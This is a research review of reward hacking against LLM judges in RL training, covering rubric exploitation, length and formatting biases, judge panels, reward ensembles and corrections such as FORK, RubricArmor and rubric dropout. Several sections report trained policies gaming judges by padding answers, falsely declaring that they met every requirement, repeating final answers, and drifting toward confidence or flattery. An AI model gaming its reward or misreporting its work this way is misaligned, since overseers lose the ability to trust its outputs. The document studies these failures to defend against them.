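
Late in the weak judge's medical run, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for things the panel could not find in the answers. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

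The panel is an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with those of medical and science experts. The panel members scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The strong training judge did equally well, and the weak one scored about 75. Some of the apparent exploitation of the strong judge may therefore be mistakes by the panel.

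The difference between the two judges also appeared on an outside test, HealthBench, which consists of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The starting model scored 0.214. Under the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The weak judge's reward kept rising, so it gave developers no reason to stop training.

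Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and developers measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. As this gap narrowed, the panel's reward rose, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in absolute value. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

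The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer at most implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or an answer on the same general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but they split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions. Both judges already had these flaws, whereas some experiments deliberately add a known bias to a rubric judge.

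### How much a more capable judge helps

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested more judges without a rubric. Each judge received a school math problem and a proposed solution, and classified only whether the final answer was correct. Wang used this verdict as the reward to train policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, without a KL penalty.

The depth of exploitation is the rise in the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, divided by the largest rise possible. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers before training and 60% afterward, the depth is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. For the smaller policy, which solved 33% of unseen problems at the start, five of the judges gave these results:

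| Judge | Depth of exploitation | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 | 21% |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges were harder to fool, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely. A judge's ability to separate right from wrong solutions before training was a better guide than its size. Across twelve pairs of judge and policy, this ability had a correlation of −0.69 with the depth of exploitation, though the uncertainty is large with so few pairs.

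No judge produced a clear improvement in accuracy on unseen problems. A reward based on the correct answer raised the larger policy's accuracy by about 5 points, so that policy's lack of clear improvement with the judges was due to the judges. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even with the correct-answer reward. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one solution that was fluent and correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

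### When the rubric itself favors longer answers

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the starting model's answers with those of the policy trained under the strong medical judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, suggest why:

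| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In the rubric-free comparison, the judges had instructions to rate conciseness and pay special attention to false claims. These instructions favor short, careful answers and may have contributed to the split. The fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste, although AI judges assessed that too. The loss of overall quality was more than twice as large under the weak judge as under the strong one.

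Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while checks for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could mislead or ramble.

The policy doesn't see the rubric, so it benefits from covering anything that might be on it. In the leap-year example, the rubric may or may not mention century years, the origin of the name or leap seconds. If an extra sentence has a 5% chance of meeting a criterion worth a tenth of the total weight, it adds 0.005 to the expected reward. It lowers the reward only if it triggers one of the few criteria for faults, so even a judge with no bias toward length would reward longer answers on average.

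The policy's behavior fits this explanation. Its answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria it met on errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training, length had a correlation of 0.53 with meeting presence criteria and no correlation with meeting the other criteria.

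The panel also gave the starting model 0.75 on medical questions when its prompt included the rubric, but only 0.25 when it didn't. Training under the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. Much of the model's problem was not knowing which points would count, and writing more is one way to make up for that. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and testing this directly would require changing the reward.

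### Charging for unnecessary content

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, made such a change. They treat the ordinary rubric reward as recall, the share of the desired content that an answer covers, and add precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. Their reward, FORK, combines the two:

reward = (1 + b²)·P·R / (b²·P + R),

where P is precision, R is recall, and b sets how much recall matters relative to precision. With b at 1, an answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 scores 0.45. Cutting its padding might lower recall to 0.8 and raise precision to 0.6, and the score would then rise to 0.69.

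A judge decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to criteria. Each criterion is worth one point, split equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences address the same criterion, each gets a quarter of a point, while a sentence that addresses two criteria can get credit from both. The judge then sets a threshold, and sentences that score below it count as unnecessary.

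Ryu and colleagues used the same starting model and medical rubrics as Mahmoud and colleagues, but a different training judge. The policy trained with FORK covered about as much of the rubric as the one trained with the ordinary reward, in answers 2.6 times shorter. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the ordinarily trained policy to the starting model in only 10.6% of comparisons, but preferred the FORK policy in 68.0%. On HealthBench, the corresponding figures were 22.1% and 74.1%. This is strong evidence that much of the loss in quality came from failing to penalize unnecessary content.

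Some of the improvement comes from how the policy was tested, because GPT-5.4 used the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, which said to rate conciseness and look for errors. Ryu and colleagues report that FORK's policy still beat the starting model under other instructions. A weakness is that every training judge they considered agreed only moderately with stronger models on which sentences were necessary, and a policy might learn to exploit those mistakes too.

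A developer could instead add criteria against padding to each rubric. Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria, one for necessity and one for factual correctness, and in a separate test gave more weight to the existing criteria against faults. FORK achieved higher precision than either change. A single yes-or-no verdict on padding gives the policy little reward for cutting one sentence from an answer with ten unnecessary ones, whereas FORK rewards each cut.

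Added criteria work better against a specific trick. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained models to follow complex instructions. In early runs, the policy began to declare that its answers met every requirement, which misled the judge. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, including one that checked for odd additions such as long self-evaluations. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments.

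*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes the same behavior in answers that lacked the required explanation. After 600 steps, all eight answers in a group received full marks for 41% of prompts, so the rubric score no longer distinguished them. The researchers measured the effect by regrading the answers with a prompt that required supporting text and gave no credit for merely claiming success.

### Repairing the criteria before training

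Developers can add a criterion against self-praise only once they know about the trick. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for loopholes before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model and repeats two steps. First, an attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Then a repair model revises the rubric until the bad answer fails, and a reviewer checks that the revision kept the other valid criteria.

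For example, a rubric might check only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks, so the repair adds a check on location. Each criterion must test only one thing, which should reduce the partial-credit mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

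The repaired rubrics picked the better answer in 77.1% of pairs across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. On one benchmark, the repaired rubrics had only slightly more criteria than the originals (4.7, up from 4.4), so the gain came from better criteria. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7%. A concrete bad answer is evidently more useful for repairing a rubric than a model's general criticism of its own rubric.

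The gains in trained policies were smaller. The researchers used 2,000 user questions to train three policies with GRPO. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were as follows:

| Policy | Before training | Original rubrics | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

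*Rubric Armor* treats these results, and similar ones with style control, as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. But the 7-billion-parameter policy's unadjusted win rate rose by 12 points while its length-controlled win rate rose by less than 5, which suggests its answers got longer. For the smallest policy, the two rates rose by almost the same amount.

### Changing which criteria count

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the criteria unchanged but, at each training step, drops a random share of those for a prompt and scores every answer in the group on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening with a tidy summary, then earns a reward only some of the time. The change needs one line of code and no extra calls to the judge.

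GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded answers to separate test questions. In ordinary medical training with an 8-billion-parameter model, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. In science, every late answer ran to the length limit. The table gives Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600:

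| Policy | Medicine: no dropout / 30% / 50% | Science: no dropout / 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

The science results are encouraging, but the medical gains are about as large as the differences between repeated runs. A second run of the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. Most of the other figures come from single runs.

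Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. The largest policy's best medical score was 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria removed. A developer who can check the policy regularly with a stronger judge might do almost as well by stopping training early. Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the later medical score below that of ordinary training, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

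Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria check for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being removed independently, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises that to 50%, and in the reported comparisons it added another 0.8 to 2.8 points. On average, both versions keep the same balance between criteria that check for the presence of something and criteria that check for faults, so dropout doesn't clearly reward the policy for writing less.

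### Comparing with a reference answer

A reference answer gives the judge information it might not have. In Wang's example, a judge given the correct total of 41 could reject 31 without checking the arithmetic. When a question has one right answer, the judge can also ignore the explanation and compare only the results, so the explanation's length and tone shouldn't affect the score.

Open-ended questions have many good answers, so the reference is only a guide. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven judges on five sets of human preferences, mostly with references written by GPT-4o. Average accuracy was 72.3% with a basic prompt and 79.1% with a reference and detailed instructions for using it. A careful prompt without a reference reached 73.7%, so most of the gain came from the reference. Earlier prompts that included a reference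 but said little about how to use it reached only about 74% to 75%.

The detailed instructions told judges to prefer brief answers unless the user had asked for an explanation, and to discourage content that went beyond the reference. This replaces an open-ended bonus for length with a target length, since an answer much longer than the reference should lose. But the target depends on whoever wrote the reference, so if references are long and full of headings, the policy may learn to write that way too.

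Shi and colleagues then trained two policies, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They first trained each one to imitate reference answers from DeepSeek-V3, then had it judge pairs of its own answers and trained it on those verdicts with DPO. Judging with references instead of without them raised average win rates by 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder requests. The policies did about as well as ones trained with a specialized reward model.

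In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that judges sometimes accepted answers with no real content, even when given a correct reference answer. A policy can learn to produce such answers because they are short and easy to write. The researchers greatly reduced the problem by training a judge on truncated answers labeled "incorrect".

### Telling the judge to ignore length and style

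The easiest change is to warn the judge about its bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a warning with self-critique, in which the judge gives a verdict, examines it for bias and then decides again. In the paper's tests, the wrong answer had an attractive cue, such as extra length, professional formatting, a confident tone or fake citations. The table shows the percentage of 500 pairs in which each judge chose the correct answer with an ordinary prompt, a warning and self-critique.

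| Cue | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |
| Confident tone | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Fake citations | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |

Warnings did almost nothing to reduce the effects of length and formatting, and accuracy fell slightly in five of the six cases. Warnings worked much better against fake citations, perhaps because a judge can ignore a citation but can't evaluate an answer without reading all of it. Self-critique helped in every case in the table, most with Gemma's preference for length.

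Self-critique had little effect on length bias unless the prompt named that bias. Claude's accuracy on the length test was 94.0% with the ordinary prompt, 94.8% when it looked for any kind of bias, and 98.6% when it looked for length bias specifically. Developers would still have to know which bias to look for, and each verdict would take extra calls to the judge.

Soumik's tests are closer to training conditions, because the two answers in each pair were equally good. Making judges reason step by step reduced the bias score for markdown from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at +0.49, markdown wins about three quarters of the time, which is still a large bias for training to amplify. None of Soumik's strategies reduced the preference for length across all the judges.

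Neither Soumik nor Yin and colleagues trained a policy on the corrected verdicts. The closest evidence is from Shi and colleagues, whose instructions to the judge discouraged wordy answers. But their judge also received reference answers, so the gains in their policies don't show what the instructions would achieve alone.

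## Averaging several different judges

Rubrics, reference answers and warnings are all meant to make one judge more reliable. A panel instead averages the scores of several unmodified judges, in the hope that their different flaws will cancel out. Developers don't have to retrain anything or name the bias in advance, so the method works with closed judges and might correct flaws that nobody has looked for. Some support comes from evaluation, where *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost.

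### What an average removes and what it keeps

A judge's score for an answer can be written as

r_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is the answer's quality, c is an error that all the judges make and u_j is an error that only judge j makes. The average over J judges is

q + c + (u_1 + … + u_J)/J.

If the individual errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, their average over J judges has a standard deviation of 0.6/√J, which is 0.3 for four judges and 0.2 for nine. Adding judges does not change the shared error c.

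If each judge votes for one answer in a pair and the reward is the average vote, the panel's bias toward a surface cue is the average of its judges' biases. On Soumik's padded pairs, Llama 3.3 70B had a length bias of +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, so a panel of the three would have a length bias of about +0.19, less than half of Llama's. But all three judges favor markdown, with scores of +0.40, +0.72 and +0.68, so the panel's markdown bias would be +0.60, which is stronger than Llama's alone.

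Optimization amplifies any bias that remains after averaging. Suppose Llama's length bias is the 0.002 points per token from the earlier Gaussian example, and the other two judges' bonuses are in proportion. The panel then adds about 0.00085 points per token, and the average answer grows by 61 tokens instead of 144. If all three judges add 0.1 points for a list, so does the panel, and the share of answers with lists still rises from 20% to 65%.

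How much bias averaging cancels depends on the judges. Claude's negative length bias is within one standard error of zero, and if its true bias is zero, the three-judge panel's length bias is +0.23. Adding Soumik's other two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, barely changes the panel's length bias (+0.18) and lowers its markdown bias only from +0.60 to +0.53. GPT-4o alone has a length bias of −0.04 and a markdown bias of +0.10, both closer to zero than either panel's. Giving Claude 74% of the weight in the three-judge panel would cancel the length bias but raise the markdown bias to +0.65.

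Majority voting produces larger biases here than averaging does, because it discards the dissenting vote that would have pulled the average back. If the reward records only which answer won the vote, and the three judges vote independently on each pair without ties, the longer answer wins 64% of the time (a bias of +0.29) and the markdown answer wins 90% of the time (a bias of +0.80).

### How many independent judges a panel contains

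Real judges' errors are partly shared, and correlation measures how much. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the sum contains J variances of σ² and J(J−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average:

σ² · [1/J + (J−1)ρ/J].

The panel is therefore worth J/(1 + (J−1)ρ) independent judges. As J grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

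In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured ρ for nine models from seven families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 pairs. The average ρ was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

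These errors are of every kind, on a task where people often disagree, so they don't show how correlated the judges' length biases are. Soumik's figures suggest judges differ more over length than over formatting. But Kohli found about the same effective number, 2.0, on preference pairs from RewardBench. More elaborate voting rules recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

### Cautious ways of combining scores

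Averaging reduces one judge's mistake without removing it. If one of five judges overrates an answer by 5 points, the average still rises by 1 point, and with β at 0.05 the policy has a strong incentive to find such answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score on the panel. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

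mean − λ · variance,

where the variance is across the judges' scores for that answer and λ sets the size of the penalty. The following made-up scores show what these rules do, along with the median, which other researchers have tried.

| Answer | Five judges' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
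| Poor, but one judge overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Good, but one judge underrates it | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Poor, but all judges overrate it | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

When one judge overrates the poor answer, only the mean ranks it above the adequate one. The minimum guards against overrating, but it also rejects a good answer because a single judge gives it a low score. No rule helps with the last answer, because the judges agree about it.

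When judges have opposite length biases, using their minimum score can keep answer length from drifting. Suppose the three judges from the Gaussian example give the same score to a 200-token answer. The judge that penalizes padding gives the lowest score to longer answers, and the judge that rewards padding most gives the lowest score to shorter ones. The minimum is therefore highest at 200 tokens, while the mean keeps rising with length. But if every judge rewards a cue, the minimum also rises as the cue becomes more common, at the rate of the least biased judge.

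Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human preferences to label pairs of answers. They flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement, then trained five much smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In best-of-N sampling, the true reward (the large model's score) never fell as N rose to 12,500 when they used the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but it eventually fell when they used the mean. Ensembles achieved a final true reward up to about 75% higher than the average single reward model with the flipped labels, and up to about 30% higher without them.

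PPO was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced the decline in true reward but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. These results provide little evidence about length bias, because the large reward model defined the true reward and any preference it had for long answers therefore counted as quality.

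### Exploits that every reward model shares

A test on human preferences had less favorable results. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed within each size. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. From these they built one kind of five-member ensemble with members from different pretraining runs, and another with members that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning seed.

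Preference training leaves the zero point for each prompt arbitrary, so taking the minimum or median across reward models may only select the model with the lowest or middle zero point. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on fixed test answers, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. This diversity made ensembles more effective. With the largest reward models and best-of-N sampling, summaries chosen by a pretraining ensemble beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for the average single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller models'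 errors, but a separate prompted judge also favored the pretraining ensemble on summaries. The choice of combining rule mattered little, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

The policies still learned tricks that all the ensemble members rewarded. On the dialogue task, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50% under the ensemble. In the preference data, lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so a developer could not have predicted the increase from those figures. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

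Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data. Optimization moves the policy into those regions, so a disagreement penalty would be smallest where a developer needs it most.

### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much compute to run as one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights into a single reward model. This works only if all the models started from the same pretrained model, since otherwise the same position in two networks can have unrelated functions. WARM therefore can't combine models with different pretraining, the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. To regain some variety, it uses different learning rates and starts the models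 from different checkpoints of one earlier training run.

In a simplified two-layer model, averaging weights also reduces the influence of rare features more than averaging scores does. Suppose each training run learns to use a certain feature with probability p. Averaging the models' scores gives that feature influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p², because both layers must learn the feature. A quirk that one run in five learns keeps 20% of its influence when scores are averaged and 4% when weights are averaged. If every run learns to reward length, p is 1 and length keeps its full influence with either method.

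In summarization, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained on a single reward model. The same language model labeled the preference data and judged these comparisons, so any bias in its labels would also have counted as quality in the comparisons. Averaging more reward models delayed the point at which the policy began to deteriorate, but going from six to ten did not raise the policy's best performance.

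### What disagreement can't reveal

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) analyzes averaging over n reward models drawn independently from the same pool. As n grows, the true reward of the policy that is best under the ensemble's mean score approaches that of the policy that is best under the pool's average judge, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the average judge is unbiased, the policy that is best under it is the right one. If the average judge overscores markdown, a larger ensemble only brings the result closer to that of optimizing for the biased score. Developers can't use the theorem to choose how many judges to average, because the gap also has a constant factor that can be enormous. With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.05, the worst-case value of that factor contains exp(40).

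Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, examine what a developer can learn from the judges' scores alone. They split the judges' errors into a part that moves the panel's average and a part that makes the judges differ from one another. When the reward is the mean score, only the first part affects it, and that part doesn't show up as disagreement. So judges can agree closely while all of them are wrong, and their average can still be accurate when they disagree widely.

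A panel's scores alone can't identify an error that all its judges share. Suppose three judges all score a markdown answer 0.6 points above the plain version. The markdown answer may be 0.6 points better, or all three judges may overrate it by that amount. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic calculated from them is too. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a correctness check or human ratings.

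Their main theorem concerns best-of-N sampling. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error across answers to one prompt. Apart from any constant offset for that prompt, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most

√(2v · log N)

on average. The loss in quality compared with the best answer in the sample is at most twice that. With 32 answers and σ = 1, the bound on the overstatement is 2.63 points for one judge. Four judges with independent errors lower it to 1.32, but with a correlation of 0.5 they lower it only to 2.08, and no number of judges can bring it below 1.86.

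The theorem assumes that the judges' scores are on a common scale and that large errors are no more frequent than under a Gaussian distribution. It also assumes either that the answers come from a fixed distribution or that large errors stay this rare after the search has reacted to earlier scores. Training can make large errors more frequent, since the policy keeps moving toward answers the judges misjudge. The result therefore applies more directly to best-of-N than to PPO or GRPO.

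Afrin and Shihab first simulated Gaussian errors in 120 settings, and the results stayed within the bounds in all of them. The loss in quality never exceeded 12% of its bound, so that bound is very loose. They then used five real judges to pick among 32 solutions to each of 120 school math problems. Picking by the panel's average score gave a correct solution 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference that could be chance. The minimum, the disagreement penalty and two other rules were not clearly better than the mean. Averaged over all possible choices of judge, five judges picked correct solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than one, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The gain looks small partly because the model writing the solutions got only 3% of them right.

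Measuring the shared error is even harder on open-ended questions. If a developer uses a stronger judge as the standard of quality, that judge's mistakes look like errors that the whole panel shares. Comparing the panel with two standards whose errors are independent would solve this. The two held-out judges that Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the math problems, but on open-ended prompts it was −0.21, so at least one of them was a poor standard for those prompts. A small DPO experiment with three training seeds was too imprecise to show whether choosing training pairs by the judges' disagreement helped.

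### Panels as the reward in recent training runs

Few published training runs from 2025 and 2026 use judges from several model families as the reward. One reason is the number of calls required, which is at least 48 per prompt with 16 answers and three judges. *AgentTune* (2026), a training system for models that use tools, keeps its prompted judge out of the GRPO loop because calling it for every answer adds a large delay for a small gain. It also varies the judge's prompt at random between calls so that the policy can't adapt to one wording. Developers could similarly pick one judge at random for each prompt, which gives the same expected reward as averaging all the judges but a noisier signal.

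*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) provides the clearest test of a mixed panel. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school math problems, using as the reward the probability that a judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model judged itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In much longer runs, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions now repeated the final answer over and over or were full of unsupported claims that it was the only logical conclusion.

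Rentschler and Roberts then added judges from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families and averaged the four log-probabilities. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found templates that most of the judges accepted. Averaging logarithms is already fairly cautious. If three judges give a solution a 90% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the combined probability is 29%, compared with 68% for an ordinary average. Showing the judge the correct answer on 1% of prompts helped far more than adding three judges, and largely prevented the collapse. When the judge saw the answer on 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable.

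Other recent work also finds that combining judges doesn't remove the flaws they share. Yue and Vance showed that a judge's wrongful rejections can teach a model to refuse. They report that a doubt shared by several judges has the same effect, and that combining the judges into a jury doesn't remove it. *Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) trains policies on rubric scores from several judges and warns that using several reduces their individual biases but not their shared ones. Its method also discards the answers on which the judges disagree most, so it could discard a dangerous medical answer because only one judge noticed the danger.

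## The case that removing one bias shifts pressure to another

Length penalties, retrained reward models, rubrics and panels can all weaken a judge's preference for long answers, but training still reinforces whatever the corrected score rewards. If the judge also favors confident phrasing, a policy that can no longer raise its score by writing more can still raise it by sounding more confident. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and make the fullest case that it is a general danger of correcting one bias at a time.

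Reward models have several biases at once. *One Bias After Another*, for example, found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in the same group of five models. The cues behind these biases are also correlated in model-written answers. A model that is unsure tends to hedge and elaborate, so its longer answers are often its less confident ones. A length penalty therefore discourages hedging, and many reward models score an answer higher without it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers in 2023, when training a classifier not to rely on one misleading cue made it rely more on another.

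### A two-cue example

Suppose that length and confidence, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's averages, are Gaussian with a correlation of −0.5. The judge adds 1 point per standard deviation of length and 0.6 per standard deviation of confidence, and β is 1. Optimization then moves the average of each cue by its covariance with the reward, divided by β:

length: 1 + (−0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7

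confidence: (−0.5 × 1) + 0.6 = 0.1

Answers become much longer and barely more confident. If a developer removes the length bonus, the shifts become −0.3 for length and 0.6 for confidence. Answers end up slightly shorter than at the start, because confident answers tend to be short. They also become much more confident than before the correction, but a developer who checked only length would miss this and think the correction had succeeded.

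The result depends on the sign of the correlation. Each cell below gives the shift in length, then the shift in confidence.

| Correlation | With the length bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.7, 0.1 | −0.3, 0.6 |
| 0 | 1.0, 0.6 | 0, 0.6 |
| +0.5 | 1.3, 1.1 | 0.3, 0.6 |

With a positive correlation, the same correction lowers confidence from 1.1 to 0.6, and with no correlation, confidence does not change. In general, removing a length weight a changes average confidence by −ρa/β, where ρ is the correlation.

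After the correction, confidence ends at 0.6 in every row because the confidence bonus alone produces that value. "Shifting pressure" is therefore a loose description, since the correction doesn't move a fixed amount of pressure from one cue to another. When length and confidence are negatively correlated, the length bonus holds confidence down and hides most of the judge's bias toward confidence, and the correction exposes it. A developer could return both cues to their starting averages by removing both bonuses, but would have to know about both.

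### Length and sycophancy in real answers

Lamparth and colleagues checked whether real cues are correlated in this way by looking at length and sycophancy. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and kept only those where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. A response that endorses such a poster is probably flattery. A language model had labeled 14,375 responses from eight models as endorsing the poster or not.

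After adjusting for the model and the post, endorsing responses were 124.5 characters (about 20 words) shorter (95% confidence interval 109 to 140). By the formula above, a length penalty should make sycophancy more common. The models also gave a separate one-word verdict on each post, and whether that verdict sided with the poster was not reliably linked to the length of the open-ended response. This is weak evidence against the finding, because the verdict came from a different query and matched the endorsement label only 72% of the time.

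A more serious gap between this measurement and the formula is that each model answered each post once, so the measurement compares different models and different posts. Training responds to the variation among one policy's answers to the same prompt, where the correlation could be weaker or have the opposite sign. Work by Beigi and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, suggests a positive link, since a policy trained to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity alone also increased the other. If that link holds, a length penalty would reduce sycophancy.

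### Five kinds of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward rose or fell and whether the average of any surface cue other than the target changed.

| True reward | Other cues unchanged | Another cue changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
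| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Training can improve the answers while also changing another cue that the judge favors. This is easy to mistake for complete success because the answers really are better. A developer might reasonably accept the result, but the changed cue could cause problems in a later round of training.

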